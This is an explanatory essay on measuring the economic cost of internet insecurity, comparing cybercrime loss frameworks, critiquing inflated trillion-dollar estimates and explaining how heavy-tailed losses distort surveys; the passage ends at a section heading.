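# Measuring the economic cost of internet insecurity

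## What counts as a cost of internet insecurity

Internet insecurity is the exposure of connected computers and their users to remote theft, spying and sabotage. Published estimates of its annual cost differ by a factor of thousands. Braue (2025), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, gives $10.5 trillion for 2025, or about $1,300 per person worldwide. Complainants reported $20.877 billion in losses that year, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America, in *The Scam Economy*, multiplied that figure by 7.1 to account for victims who never report, and got $148.2 billion. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) puts the cost of crimes that computers made possible at tens of cents per citizen.

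Engineers, firms and governments opened the internet to the world before anyone had secured it, and dealt with the damage as it came. The size of that damage is evidence about whether this was a reasonable choice. If the damage has stayed small relative to the benefits, the approach was tolerable, and perhaps a precedent for other technologies, including AI. That would be much harder to argue if the losses were $10.5 trillion a year, close to a tenth of world output.

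The early internet served people who mostly knew one another. In 1987 it had about 10,000 hosts (connected computers) and almost no commercial use, according to Kim (2022), *CS244 Lecture 2*. David Clark of MIT, its chief protocol architect from 1981, later told the Washington Post that the designers knew untrustworthy people existed and "thought we could exclude them" (reprinted in Bibliobytes' *Internet of Crime*, 2015). Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocols that carry data between networks, left out public-key cryptography (which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key) because adding it would have delayed a working test. He thought security could be added later. *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, a blog post by the security vendor KnowBe4, quotes his interview and objects that the US National Security Agency had also resisted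 encryption of the protocols in 1978.

In November 1988, a program now known as the Morris worm copied itself from machine to machine across the network. Clark was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news broke, according to HSToday's *A Flaw In the Design*. Despite this warning, the US government let commercial traffic onto the network in the first half of the 1990s and then left the main lines to private carriers. Technology companies did better by shipping early than by shipping secure products, a complaint that the hacker group L0pht took to the government in the same decade, according to the Lowy Institute. When attackers found a weakness, companies usually issued a patch, which corrects the faulty program but leaves the design beneath it unchanged. "Deploy-first" refers to this pattern of releasing a technology widely and repairing its weaknesses as people exploit them.

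### One theft, several costs

Much of the disagreement between estimates of the total cost comes from differences in what they count. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) sets out a framework that separates offenders' revenue from everyone else's losses. The UK Ministry of Defence requested the study after a widely doubted report put Britain's losses at £27 billion a year.

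Suppose a criminal sends out spam that imitates a bank's emails. The messages go through a botnet, a network of ordinary computers that malicious software has put under someone else's control. One customer types a password into the false website, and the criminal withdraws $1,000. (The amounts are invented.)

*Criminal revenue* is the criminal's gross receipts, here $1,000, without deducting lawful business expenses such as web hosting. If the criminal paid a spammer to send the messages, the spammer's fee is also criminal revenue.

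*Direct loss* is the monetary value of the damage the victim suffers. It includes the same $1,000, plus the time spent sorting out the account. The customer and the bank's staff spend six hours on this between them, which at $25 an hour adds $150 and brings the direct loss to $1,150. Purchases that the customer has to put off would add more. If the bank refunds the customer, the bank bears the loss instead, but the total stays the same. Distress is a direct loss by definition, but Anderson and colleagues generally leave it out because it is hard to measure and victims usually cannot sue for it.

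*Indirect loss* is a cost to society that nobody can assign to one victim. For example, people who hear about an online banking fraud go back to using branches, so the bank has to keep more branches open. The bank also stops emailing its customers. The cost to owners of cleaning computers infected by a botnet is an indirect loss too, because criminals use the same botnet for many different crimes, and adding the cleanup to the cost of each crime would count it repeatedly.

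*Defence cost* is what people spend and put up with to prevent, detect and police attacks. It covers spam filters, antivirus software, staff training, detectives, and firms that get fake websites taken offline. It also includes the annoyance of missing an important message because a filter marked it as spam.

The cost to society is then a plain sum:

cost to society = direct loss + indirect loss + defence cost

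Criminal revenue stays out of it. The stolen $1,000 is already inside the direct loss.

The British Home Office instead sorts the same items by time, into costs in anticipation of crime, as a consequence of it and in response to it. Heyburn, Whitehead and colleagues (2020) summarise this scheme in *Analysis of the full costs of cyber security breaches*. It puts stolen funds, which a bank can count exactly, in the same "consequence" category as brand damage, which is mostly guesswork. Anderson and colleagues had rejected a similar scheme because it mixed direct and indirect costs in this way. Their own categories also fit the decisions that companies and governments have to make. A company buys protection as long as it reduces direct losses by at least its price. A government has reason to count indirect losses too, and to pay for more policing as long as each extra pound reduces the combined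 losses by at least a pound.

### Spam, where the categories come apart

The best-known example in the 2012 study is a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners around $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion, or $370 for each dollar the botnet earned. The study compares such criminals to a thief who strips the lead from a church roof, earning a little money but leaving a repair bill in the tens of thousands.

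The comparison is loose. The $2.7 million is what one spammer, nicknamed GeRa, and some associates earned over three years from SpamIt, a programme that paid spammers a commission on sales of knockoff medicines. They made at least 80,000 sales, which brought SpamIt more than $6 million. The figure comes from Krebs on Security (2012), a journalist's investigation that drew on SpamIt's leaked database, and it excludes anything GeRa earned after moving to a rival programme. Stefan Savage, a co-author of the 2012 study, also told Krebs on Security that the evidence did not prove that GeRa ran the botnet.

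The billion-dollar figure is even less certain. The only market figure Anderson and colleagues give for it is a 2005 estimate of $1.31 billion in worldwide sales of content filtering, which blocks many things besides adverts for pills. The comparison also sets one botnet's earnings against worldwide filter sales. The pharmacies' takings are criminal revenue too, and the study puts that entire online trade at no more than about $288 million for 2010. The ratio of filtering sales to that revenue is closer to five to one than several hundred to one.

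Even so, people seem to have paid more to keep spam out than the senders and their clients took in. Hardly any of the cost was money stolen from victims, since researchers who placed hundreds of test orders received the goods in all but a handful of cases. Anderson and colleagues think that arresting the spammers would have been more rational than paying to block spam. They may be right, but the spending was not necessarily wasteful, because the filters are presumably part of the reason that spam earned so little.

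### Where to draw the boundary

Even with the categories settled, a total depends on which events it covers. For Britain, the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021) cites a Home Office figure of £1.1 billion for 2015–16, while the UK government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025) estimates £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. Ten years of growth in crime may explain some of that gap, but the choice of which events to count can produce gaps just as wide even when crime hasn't changed.

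Anyone measuring the cost of internet insecurity must decide whether to count old crimes that move online. Around 2012, welfare fraud in Britain ran at 0.8% of spending, a little over £1.2 billion a year, and the rate had barely changed since people claimed in person. The government was about to move all claims online. The European Commission's definition of cybercrime includes traditional fraud committed over electronic networks, so the whole £1.2 billion would become cybercrime even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues separated traditional crimes such as tax and welfare fraud, "transitional" crimes such as payment card fraud, whose methods the internet changed, and new crimes such as fake antivirus software. They declined to publish a grand total. British officials similarly distinguish cyber-dependent crimes, which need a computer, from cyber-enabled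 crimes, which exist offline but can reach more people faster online. Clayton (2020), a co-author of the study, summarises its results as a cost per person ranging from ten cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on the group of crimes.

Some losses are transfers, meaning that the money passes to someone else, as when a thief steals $1,000. The hours that staff spend rebuilding wiped computers are lost for good, as is the output of a factory that stands idle during the repairs. A measure of how much poorer cybercrime makes the world would therefore include the hours and the output but leave out the $1,000. The Home Office framework treats fines the same way. A firm that pays a fine after a breach bears the full amount, but the net cost to society is zero because the state receives the money.

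Anderson and colleagues count stolen money as a cost because they define direct loss as the victim's loss, whoever ends up with the cash. This is reasonable, since few people think a thief's gain should cancel a victim's loss, and money that goes to a gang abroad is a loss to the victim's country. But the resulting figure measures harm to victims, not output that the world failed to produce. Braue conflates the two, calling the $10.5 trillion the "greatest transfer of economic wealth in history" under a headline that presents it as a cost to the world.

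Indirect losses also include transfers. In a 2010 Eurostat survey, 14% of British consumers said security worries had kept them from buying something online. Most of those purchases were probably made in shops instead, so the online retailers' losses were largely gains for shops, and society lost only the easier searching that online shopping allows. Music copying may even produce a net gain. A Dutch government study that Anderson and colleagues cite found that consumers gained two dollars of value for each dollar the music industry lost.

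The last boundary question is whether to count accidents and attacks by states. Insecurity can cause losses that crime statistics miss because no criminal is involved. An employee who leaves a company database open to the web by mistake has caused a breach before any thief finds it, and *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the 2019 follow-up to the 2012 study, suggests that such misconfiguration may now cause as many breaches as phishing. The follow-up also had to address NotPetya, a worm that a state released and that caused some companies large losses as a side effect. Espionage is harder still, and the 2012 study left it out for lack of reliable evidence. The UK government research puts attempted theft of intellectual property at between £1 billion and £8.5 billion for 2024, separately from its £14.7 billion estimate. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*,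 a 2018 report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used a wide boundary that included six broad groups of attackers. The wide boundary seems better for judging the deploy-first internet, since worms released by states exploit the same weaknesses as those released by thieves.

### Crime on the internet and the insecurity of the internet

The same question about the deploy-first internet tends to have the opposite answer for fraud. Cryptocurrency investment scams are the largest source of losses in the FBI figures for 2025, at $7.2 billion. They usually start with a text message, an advert or a match on a dating app. The scammer moves the conversation to a messaging service, introduces the victim to supposed experts, and steers the victim to a trading site that displays invented profits. These profits, and sometimes the offer of a loan, encourage the victim to send more money.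 When the victim tries to withdraw it, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

This scam can succeed without anyone breaking into a system, while the phone, the messaging service and the cryptocurrency network all work as intended. The loss is a cost of crime on the internet, but patching every vulnerability would not have prevented it.

Cyber-enabled fraud, meaning old kinds of deception carried out over the internet, accounts for 85% of the losses reported to the FBI. The FBI groups five other types of crime as cyber threats: botnets, data breaches, malware, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and SIM swaps, in which an offender takes over someone's phone number. Together they account for about $518 million, or 2.5% of reported losses.

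That 2.5% understates the share due to insecurity. The ransomware figure of $32 million normally excludes lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount. The five types also exclude theft of personal data ($1.3 billion) and business email compromise ($3.0 billion), in which an offender poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, often from a hacked mailbox.

A better test than the crime's label is what would have happened if the internet's makers had built or released it with stronger safeguards. Prompt patching would have stopped a good deal of ransomware but not the fake trading site. Strict identity checks might have stopped some of the scammers, but they would also have made the internet less open for every honest user. So the answer depends on which safeguards one imagines and whether they were ever available. CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity* quotes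 David Crocker, who worked on the early network, as calling it "silly" to think that engineers could have solved decades ago what they still can't solve.

### Typical incidents and total losses

Some of the arithmetic causes as much trouble as the definitions. Suppose that, of ten incidents in a year, two cost $100 each, four cost $1,000 each, two cost $10,000 each, one costs $100,000 and one costs $10 million. The total is $10,124,200.

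The *median* is the middle value when the losses stand in order of size. With ten of them it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are both $1,000. The *arithmetic mean* is the total divided by the number of cases. The *geometric mean* is the nth root of the product of n values, so here one multiplies all ten losses together and takes the tenth root. (Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the same answer. In powers of ten the logarithms are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 7, their average is 3.6, and 10 to the power 3.6 is about 3,981.)

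| Average | Value | Value times ten incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Geometric mean | $3,981 | $39,810 |
| Arithmetic mean | $1,012,420 | $10,124,200 |

Only the arithmetic mean, multiplied by the number of incidents, gives the total loss. In the FBI report, a mean loss of $20,699 times 1,008,597 complaints gives the total of $20.877 billion. The median and the geometric mean describe what a typical incident costs, so a small firm wondering what to expect should probably prefer them. Neither can be multiplied by the number of incidents to get a national total, and in this example the geometric mean would understate the total by a factor of about 250.

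The averages differ so much because the losses have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. Here one incident accounts for almost 99% of it. If that incident had cost $100 million instead of $10 million, the median would stay the same, the geometric mean would rise to about $5,000, and the arithmetic mean would rise to $10 million. A researcher whose sample missed the $10 million incident would find a mean of $13,800 and could not tell from the nine remaining figures that it was too low by a factor of seventy.

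## The trillion-dollar figures and how they were produced

In January 2009 the antivirus company McAfee announced that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion in a year, a figure it reached by scaling up the losses that about 1,000 firms had reported in a survey. Multiplying an average loss by a number of victims gives a reliable total only if both numbers are reliable. McAfee did not publish its full calculation, and much of its total was the supposed value of stolen business secrets. Later totals have been as much as ten times higher, and most of them share at least one of these weaknesses.

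### The trillion dollars of 2009

McAfee surveyed information technology executives in several countries, and researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers. The firms estimated that they had lost intellectual property (designs, formulas, business plans and other valuable knowledge) worth a combined $4.6 billion in 2008, an average of $4.6 million each. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), investigating for the news organisation ProPublica, found that the $1 trillion figure appeared in McAfee's press release but not in the report on the survey. McAfee issued the release at the World Economic Forum in Davos without explaining the number. Three years later a McAfee spokesman told the journalists that a group of technology, marketing and sales staff had produced it by multiplying the average loss per company by the number of similar companies in the countries studied.

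About 217,000 companies would each have to lose $4.6 million for the total to reach $1 trillion. Each firm in the survey therefore stood for more than 200 firms, and any exaggeration in its answer was multiplied by the same factor. One of the Purdue researchers saw the $1 trillion figure in a draft of the press release and raised concerns, because the team had not produced it. McAfee listed Ross Anderson, who led the 2012 study of cybercrime costs, as a contributor, but he had not known about the figure and called its intellectual quality "below abysmal".

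In the same year, Edward Amoroso of the telephone company AT&T told a US Senate committee that cybercrime *revenues* were also about $1 trillion, according to Straight Statistics' *Cybercrime claims*. Criminal revenue is usually well below the victims' losses, so although the numbers match, Amoroso's would imply a far larger loss than McAfee's and does not confirm it.

### Detica's £27 billion

In February 2011 Detica, a company owned by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, published *The Cost of Cyber Crime* in partnership with the Cabinet Office, the British government's central department. The report estimated that cyber crime cost Britain £27 billion a year, or about 1.8% of GDP, with £21 billion of that falling on companies. City AM's *Cyber crime costs £27bn* (2011) lists the largest items as £9.2 billion for stolen intellectual property and £7.6 billion for industrial espionage, such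 as finding out a rival's bid for a contract. Together they make up 62% of the total. Detica left out the cost of antivirus software and other defences, which it regarded as ordinary spending.

Detica calculated the £9.2 billion industry by industry. It started with the value that an industry adds to the economy and multiplied this by four fractions: the share due to intellectual property, the share of that property that thieves steal online, the share of the stolen property that they can exploit, and the share of revenue that the owner loses as a result. In a hypothetical industry that adds £10 billion a year and owes a fifth of this to intellectual property, the loss is £25 million if thieves steal 5% of that property, can exploit half of what they steal, and cost the owners half the revenue from what they exploit. If they steal 20% instead, the loss is £100 million.

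The result depends heavily on the theft rate, but Detica had no data on theft. It assumed that thieves steal in proportion to their motivation, which it judged from factors such as how innovative an industry is and how much a rival would gain by getting to market sooner. Its cases range from a best case, in which thieves take very little, to a worst case, in which they take most of what is worth taking. The £27 billion comes from a "most likely" case in between. *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, objected that Detica did not publish the theft probabilities for any of the three cases. Without them, outsiders could not check the total or see how much it would change if the probabilities were slightly different.

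The figures for citizens were based on more data, though still not much. For identity theft, Detica multiplied the number of reported incidents by their average cost, then scaled up the result on the assumption that victims report only one case in 15. A second calculation gave a similar answer, and the average of the two was £1.7 billion. This matched an estimate by CIFAS, a British fraud-prevention body, but the match is weak confirmation because Detica had drawn on information from CIFAS.

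Detica acknowledged in its report that the share of intellectual property stolen "cannot at present be measured with any degree of confidence" and called its results illustrative. The first line of the Cabinet Office's press release, *Report released into the cost of cyber crime* (2011), gave the £27 billion figure as fact, without these caveats.

### The price of a copied design

If a spy copies an engine design that a firm spent £100 million developing, the firm still has the design. Its loss is the profit it would have made without the theft minus the profit it actually makes. That could be close to nothing if the spy's employer lacks the skill to build the engine or never opens the files. It could also be more than £100 million if a rival uses the copy to take over a market worth several times the development cost. The development cost can therefore understate or overstate the loss. In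 practice it probably overstates it, because using the full development cost treats every theft as if it had destroyed the design.

In one of the worst cases, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel stole technology in 2011 from AMSC, an American supplier. According to evidence at the trial, AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, about half its workforce. Alma Economics' *Economic Impact of Intellectual Property and Knowledge Assets Theft from Cyber Attacks* (2025) describes the case but also cites research in which most thefts of trade secrets had no unusual effect on the victim's share price. By contrast, another study it cites found that the average targeted firm lost about $31 million a year in the value of its patents, compared with the $155 million worth that the average firm in the sample produced.

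Alma's own estimate, made for the British government, starts from changes in the victims' sales. Alma matched a commercial database of cyber incidents with the accounts of 3,570 British firms from 2014 to 2023, and found 95 malicious breaches at 78 of them. It then compared each firm's sales growth in the year of an attack with its growth in other years, allowing for changes that affected all firms at once. Attacks were associated with a fall of about 2% in sales growth, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. For firms with a turnover below £44 million, the fall was 16%, which is statistically significant. Sales seemed to recover the following year.

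To estimate the national loss, Alma needed to know how many firms lose intellectual property in a year. In a government survey, half of firms reported a breach or attack. Alma treated 13% of those attacks as successful, and 7.7% of the successful ones as involving theft of intellectual property. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.5% of firms, which implies a national loss of £1 billion for 2024. Alma's upper estimate of £8.5 billion leaves out the 13% because the incident database does not show which attacks succeeded. This raises the share of firms to 3.8%.

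This method is better than Detica's because it begins with real accounts, but the evidence is thin. Smaller firms produce about half of business turnover, and the estimated effect on them is eight times the effect on large firms. They therefore account for roughly nine-tenths of Alma's total, but the sample contains only 18 attacks on them. The database category also covers stolen customer data, which may have nothing to do with trade secrets. On the other hand, Alma could study only firms that survived, so it would miss a theft that bankrupted its victim.

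Alma's range is 0.04% to 0.30% of GDP. Detica's £9.2 billion was about 0.6% of GDP at the time. Including espionage, some of which Alma's broad definition of "knowledge assets" probably covers, raises that to 1.1%. Detica's estimate may therefore have been too high by a factor of two or by a factor of more than twenty, and there isn't enough evidence at present to tell which. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a review of 27 estimates for the research organisation GovAI, left intellectual property out of its total because methods of valuing it tend to rely on subjective judgement.

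### McAfee tries again

In 2013 McAfee paid the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, to build an economic model of the losses. CSIS (2013) contrasted the new work with "years of guesswork" and put the cost to the United States at $100 billion a year and as many as 508,000 jobs. Its worldwide estimate was $300 billion, less than a third of the figure McAfee had announced in Davos.

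The partners' later totals climbed back up. A chart in *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime* (Malekos Smith and Lostri, 2020) gives $475 billion for 2014, $522.5 billion for 2018 and $945 billion for 2020, the last just over 1% of world GDP. The report added $145 billion of security spending, a defence cost, to reach its headline figure of more than $1 trillion. Its text gives the 2018 figure as about $600 billion. Growth from 2018 to 2020 is 58% using that figure and 81% using the chart's $522.5 billion.

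For the calculation, Malekos Smith and Lostri refer to "the model developed for earlier reports", which they don't describe. They list their inputs (published national losses, a survey of 1,500 companies, and interviews with officials) but don't explain how they combined them into $945 billion. They attribute two-thirds of the monetary losses to financial crime and stolen intellectual property, though they concede that a theft may not cause a direct loss if the thieves fail to use what they took. They also say better reporting explains part of the increase since 2018, which would mean that crime grew more slowly than the totals.

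*Cybercrime as a Tax on the Internet Economy* (Schneier, 2016) highlights the 2014 report's claim that cybercrime takes 15% to 20% of the value the internet creates. That share is the partners' own loss estimate divided by an "internet economy" of $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year, so it is no more reliable than the loss estimate. If it were right, it would be a strong argument against the deploy-first internet.

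The $945 billion figure is not absurd, despite its missing workings. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they exclude several kinds of loss that McAfee and CSIS include.

### Ten trillion by compounding

Steve Morgan, the editor of the research and publishing firm Cybersecurity Ventures, thought the 2020 figure far too low. In *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime*, Morgan (2020) judged that the 2009 figure of $1 trillion had been "on the money". Cybersecurity Ventures had begun its own series of much larger estimates in August 2016, when Morgan (2016), in *Hackerpocalypse*, predicted that the annual cost would grow from $3 trillion in 2015 to $6 trillion in 2021. This covers many kinds of loss, including stolen money and intellectual property, lost productivity and harm to reputation.

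*Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you*, a blog post by Warner (2021), traces the $3 trillion to one scenario in a 2014 report, not to a sum of estimates for the items on the list. Cybersecurity Ventures took the number from a Microsoft blog post of January 2016, which attributed it to the World Economic Forum. The Forum's report, published with the consultancy McKinsey, was about the future value of technologies such as cloud computing. In the scenario, attackers get ahead of defenders, governments and companies respond with restrictive rules, and the rules slow innovation, with a total economic impact of around $3 trillion. Warner points out that this was a cumulative figure for the years to 2020, or about $500 billion a year, and that the impact would occur only if the new rules were introduced.

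A conditional forecast of slower innovation over six years was thus presented as the actual cost of crime in one year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the number a third meaning in 2015 when he described it as "market value destroyed", according to SmartCompany (2016). SandHill (2016) lists several other estimates that the *Hackerpocalypse* report quotes, including one of $400 billion a year by the insurer Lloyd's.

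The later figures in the series follow smooth growth curves from this base. Cybersecurity Ventures (2021) expected costs to grow by 15% a year to $10.5 trillion in 2025, which is what $6 trillion becomes after four years of growth at exactly 15%. The newest edition, *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026), describes the firm as having been "compounding upward" from the two earlier figures and forecasts $12.2 trillion for 2031.

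| Period | Published figures | Constant annual growth that links them |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2021 | $3 trillion to $6 trillion | 12.2% |
| 2021 to 2025 | $6 trillion to $10.5 trillion | 15% |
| 2025 to 2031 | $10.5 trillion to $12.2 trillion | 2.5% |

Measured losses don't follow this pattern. The losses that victims reported to the FBI rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025. Cybersecurity Ventures first published its $10.5 trillion figure for 2025 in November 2020, and in August 2026 it was still giving that figure as what it had "predicted". It also gives no data to support the drop in annual growth from 15% to 2.5%, only the remark that the underground economy is maturing. At 15%, the total for 2031 would have been $24 trillion.

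The $10.5 trillion figure is about 9% of world output for 2025, which was roughly $115 trillion. A loss that large is not impossible, since thieves can take savings as well as income. But the American economy is a little over a quarter of the world's, so its proportional share of the loss would be about $2.8 trillion. That is more than 130 times what victims reported to the FBI for the same year, and nearly 19 times the Consumer Federation of America's figure, which already allows for victims who don't report their losses.

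Some of the publisher's own numbers are hard to reconcile. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Ransomware Damage To Cost The World $74B In 2026* (2026) puts ransomware, one of the most feared kinds of attack, at less than 1% of the firm's total, which leaves about $10.7 trillion for everything else. A press release for Braue's 2025 article gives the cost in 2020 as "around 1 trillion", although the series gives $6 trillion for 2021. Lukosiute and colleagues list the 2024 edition, which gives a figure of $9.5 trillion, under "no published methods".

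### What can be said for a large figure

Defenders of these totals rightly point out that many victims never report a crime. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a former head of the FBI's complaint centre who thought only 10% to 12% of victims filed complaints. Espionage is even harder to count, because the victim may never notice that someone has copied a file. One lawyer whom Maass and Rajagopalan interviewed thought the problem was "enormous" and its cost in dollars impossible to measure. Estimates that leave out losses that nobody can measure will be too low, possibly by a lot.

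Even so, under-reporting cannot account for the largest figures. Lukosiute and colleagues took the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2024, multiplied it by ten for unreported crime, and then by 3.8 to scale it from the American economy to the world's, which gave $631 billion. They suspect that the factor of ten is too high, because victims with large losses are probably more likely to report them. Cybersecurity Ventures' total for that year is 15 times as large. Repair bills and espionage would have to make up the difference, and nobody has published evidence of espionage losses on that scale.

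The other defence is that the figures prompted action. Cybersecurity Ventures' *The Cascading Economic Ripple Effects Of Cybercrime* (2026) credits the $10.5 trillion forecast with being a "wake-up call" for governments and businesses. A rough number is enough for deciding whether to act, and anyone who had ignored the problem before 2009 was probably better off hearing an exaggerated account of it than none. But it is not enough for deciding what to do, because a government that believed Detica would put most of its effort into guarding company secrets, while one that believed the FBI's complaint data would go after investment fraud.

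### Who gains, and how the numbers spread

The companies that publish or sponsor these totals mostly sell protection against the losses. McAfee sold antivirus software, and Detica sold data protection products. ZDNet Asia's *Cybercrime cost estimate is 'sales exercise', say experts* (2011) quotes Peter Sommer of the London School of Economics, who called the Detica report "puffery" for its parent company. Herjavec Group, a security services firm, sponsored *Hackerpocalypse*, and the 2021 edition carried an advertisement for another vendor's product. Cybersecurity Ventures also forecasts security sales, which reach $1 trillion a year by 2031 in its *Official 2026 Cybersecurity Market Report* (2025). Public agencies have a motive to exaggerate too, since a bigger threat supports a bigger budget. Anderson and colleagues thought that vendors and security agencies sometimes played up threats on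 purpose, but attributed other errors to poor sampling.

But commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Communications of the ACM's *Cybercrime* contrasts McAfee's $1 trillion with the $110 billion estimated by Symantec, its closest competitor, which had just as much reason to exaggerate. Repetition probably explains much of the rest. Journalists and officials want a single number, and the largest one makes the best headline. McAfee's spokesman told Maass and Rajagopalan that the company had planned only the survey report, but worked out a total because people kept asking for one.

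Within four months, in May 2009, President Obama cited losses of up to $1 trillion in a speech on cybersecurity, and the footnote in the accompanying policy review pointed to McAfee's press release. Melissa Hathaway, who had overseen the review, told Maass and Rajagopalan that the apparent link to Purdue had made the estimate seem sound, and that she stopped using it after looking into how McAfee had produced it. Others kept using it, including General Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, who cited the $1 trillion in July 2012 while urging Congress to pass new legislation. He also called cyberattacks "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", and Cybersecurity Ventures has used almost the same phrase in successive editions.

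Alexander also cited a figure of $250 billion a year for intellectual property stolen from American companies, and credited it to Symantec. Maass and Rajagopalan tried to find the source. Symantec had taken the figure from a paper that cited a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said it had not developed the number and referred them to a Justice Department document, which credited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a paper by the US Chamber of Commerce, which gave the FBI as its source. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, the main sponsors of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, used the $250 billion figure on the Senate floor to argue for a vote on their bill, citing Alexander.

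Microsoft's *Building a safer world with our partners*, an announcement of new security services, likewise repeats the whole series of $3 trillion, $6 trillion and $10.5 trillion, which began with the $3 trillion figure in a sentence on Microsoft's own blog.

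## Why surveys and complaint counts mislead

Most estimates of the cost of cybercrime start from a survey or a count of complaints. Vendors and careful independent researchers use both methods, and both can be wrong by a large factor even when used honestly.

### How one answer becomes a billion dollars

In 2011 two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, argued that nobody should put any faith in the surveys of cybercrime losses that existed at the time. Their argument begins with the usual way of turning answers into a national total:

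estimated total = (population ÷ number of respondents) × sum of the losses they report

Florêncio and Herley's newspaper article *The Cybercrime Wave That Wasn't* (2012) gives an example in which 5,000 survey respondents represent 200 million people. Each respondent represents 40,000 people, so every dollar that someone reports losing adds $40,000 to the estimated total loss. One person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 adds $1 billion.

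A few people account for most losses, so a survey's estimate of the total can depend on a handful of answers. In a voting poll, by contrast, one liar among 5,000 respondents shifts the result by only a fiftieth of a percentage point. Florêncio and Herley compare losses to wealth. The richest 1% of American households own about a third of the country's wealth, and a random sample of 1,000 households includes about ten of them. Those ten answers supply a third of the estimated total, as much as the poorest 900 households combined, so a sample that represents the population well can still give a poor estimate of its wealth.

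A Pareto distribution, a standard formula for heavy-tailed quantities, shows how quickly this gets worse. If k is the tail index, which measures how fast large values become rare, the top fraction P of people hold a share of the total equal to

share = P^(1 − 1/k)

For American wealth, k is about 1.32, which gives the top 1% a share of 33%. At 1.13 their share is 59%, and it approaches 100% as k approaches 1. The US Federal Reserve's wealth survey handles this concentration by sampling very rich households separately. Cybercrime surveys can't do the same because nobody has a list of the biggest victims.

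When losses are concentrated in a few victims, most samples miss the largest losses and give a total that is too low, while a few include one and give a total that is far too high. This alone doesn't push estimates up on average. False answers do, because nobody can report a negative loss. Someone who lost $200 can understate it by at most $200 but can overstate it by any amount, and the large majority who lost nothing can only overstate.

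Surveys of sexual behaviour suggest that a few exaggerated answers distort averages. Men report between three and nine times as many female partners as women report male ones, although the two averages must be equal in a closed population with as many men as women. Most of the gap comes from a small number of men who claim 100 partners or more. The gap almost disappears among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20. Cybercrime surveys have no second group whose answers would reveal such an error.

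*Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (Schneier, 2012), a blog post, quoted the $25,000 example. Several readers objected that errors can cancel, since a respondent who is too embarrassed to admit a real $25,000 loss offsets one who invents a loss of the same size. They are right that Florêncio and Herley put the point too strongly, but errors cancel this way only if the sample includes someone with a large loss, and such people are rare. The objection is stronger for scams, which embarrass people. A Stanford Center on Longevity review, cited by the Consumer Federation of America, found that many survey participants under-report being victims of fraud, with error rates as high as 78%. A fraud survey could therefore fail to identify most of the victims it reaches and still overstate total losses because of one exaggerated answer.

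Non-response also biases surveys. When victims are rare, the victim rate a survey measures is roughly the true rate multiplied by the victims' response rate and divided by everyone else's. Suppose researchers contact 1,000 people, 20 of them victims, and half the victims reply but only a tenth of the others do. They get answers from 10 victims and 98 non-victims, and conclude that 9% of people are victims instead of 2%. If shame makes victims less likely than others to respond, the survey underestimates the rate.

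A survey about a rare crime also reaches few victims. If the crime affects 2% of people, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 victims, and if their losses are as concentrated as wealth, one of them will account for about half the estimate. Some respondents also make things up for no obvious reason. If 1% of people suffer a crime and another 1% invent one, half the reported cases are fictitious, however large the sample.

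### What happened in real surveys

In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and found about 181 victims. It discarded two answers, one because the loss was not identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the rest of the record. According to Florêncio and Herley, including those two answers would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of $15.6 billion.

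The FTC estimated the cost of identity theft at $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. If the FTC had kept the two answers, its 2006 estimate would have been about $53 billion, in line with the others. The apparent collapse in identity theft in 2006 may therefore mean only that the FTC checked its outliers more strictly that year.

Surveys of phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to obtain passwords, rest on even fewer people. The research firms Javelin and Gartner each questioned 4,000 people. Javelin found about three who had lost their identity details to phishing, and Gartner found about 128 phishing victims in 2006. Gartner's survey the following year gave a mean loss of $857 and a median of $200. If losses follow a Pareto curve with that mean and median, the top 1% of victims account for 59% of the money. In a sample of 128 victims, that 1% is about one person. Gartner's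 victim rate was also about ten times as high as estimates that researchers made without surveys. Florêncio and Herley attribute the difference to victims' greater readiness to respond.

Their New York Times article goes further, saying that one or two people appear to supply 90% of the estimate in some surveys. Except in the FTC case, such shares generally come from fitting a curve to published averages rather than from individual answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It is still useful to check, as they recommend, whether the mean is several times the median, which shows that a few answers dominate. They would discard any survey that doesn't publish both figures.

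These problems mean that the surveys can't measure the true losses, which may still be large. A survey that missed the largest victims would have underestimated the total.

### A survey built to avoid these faults

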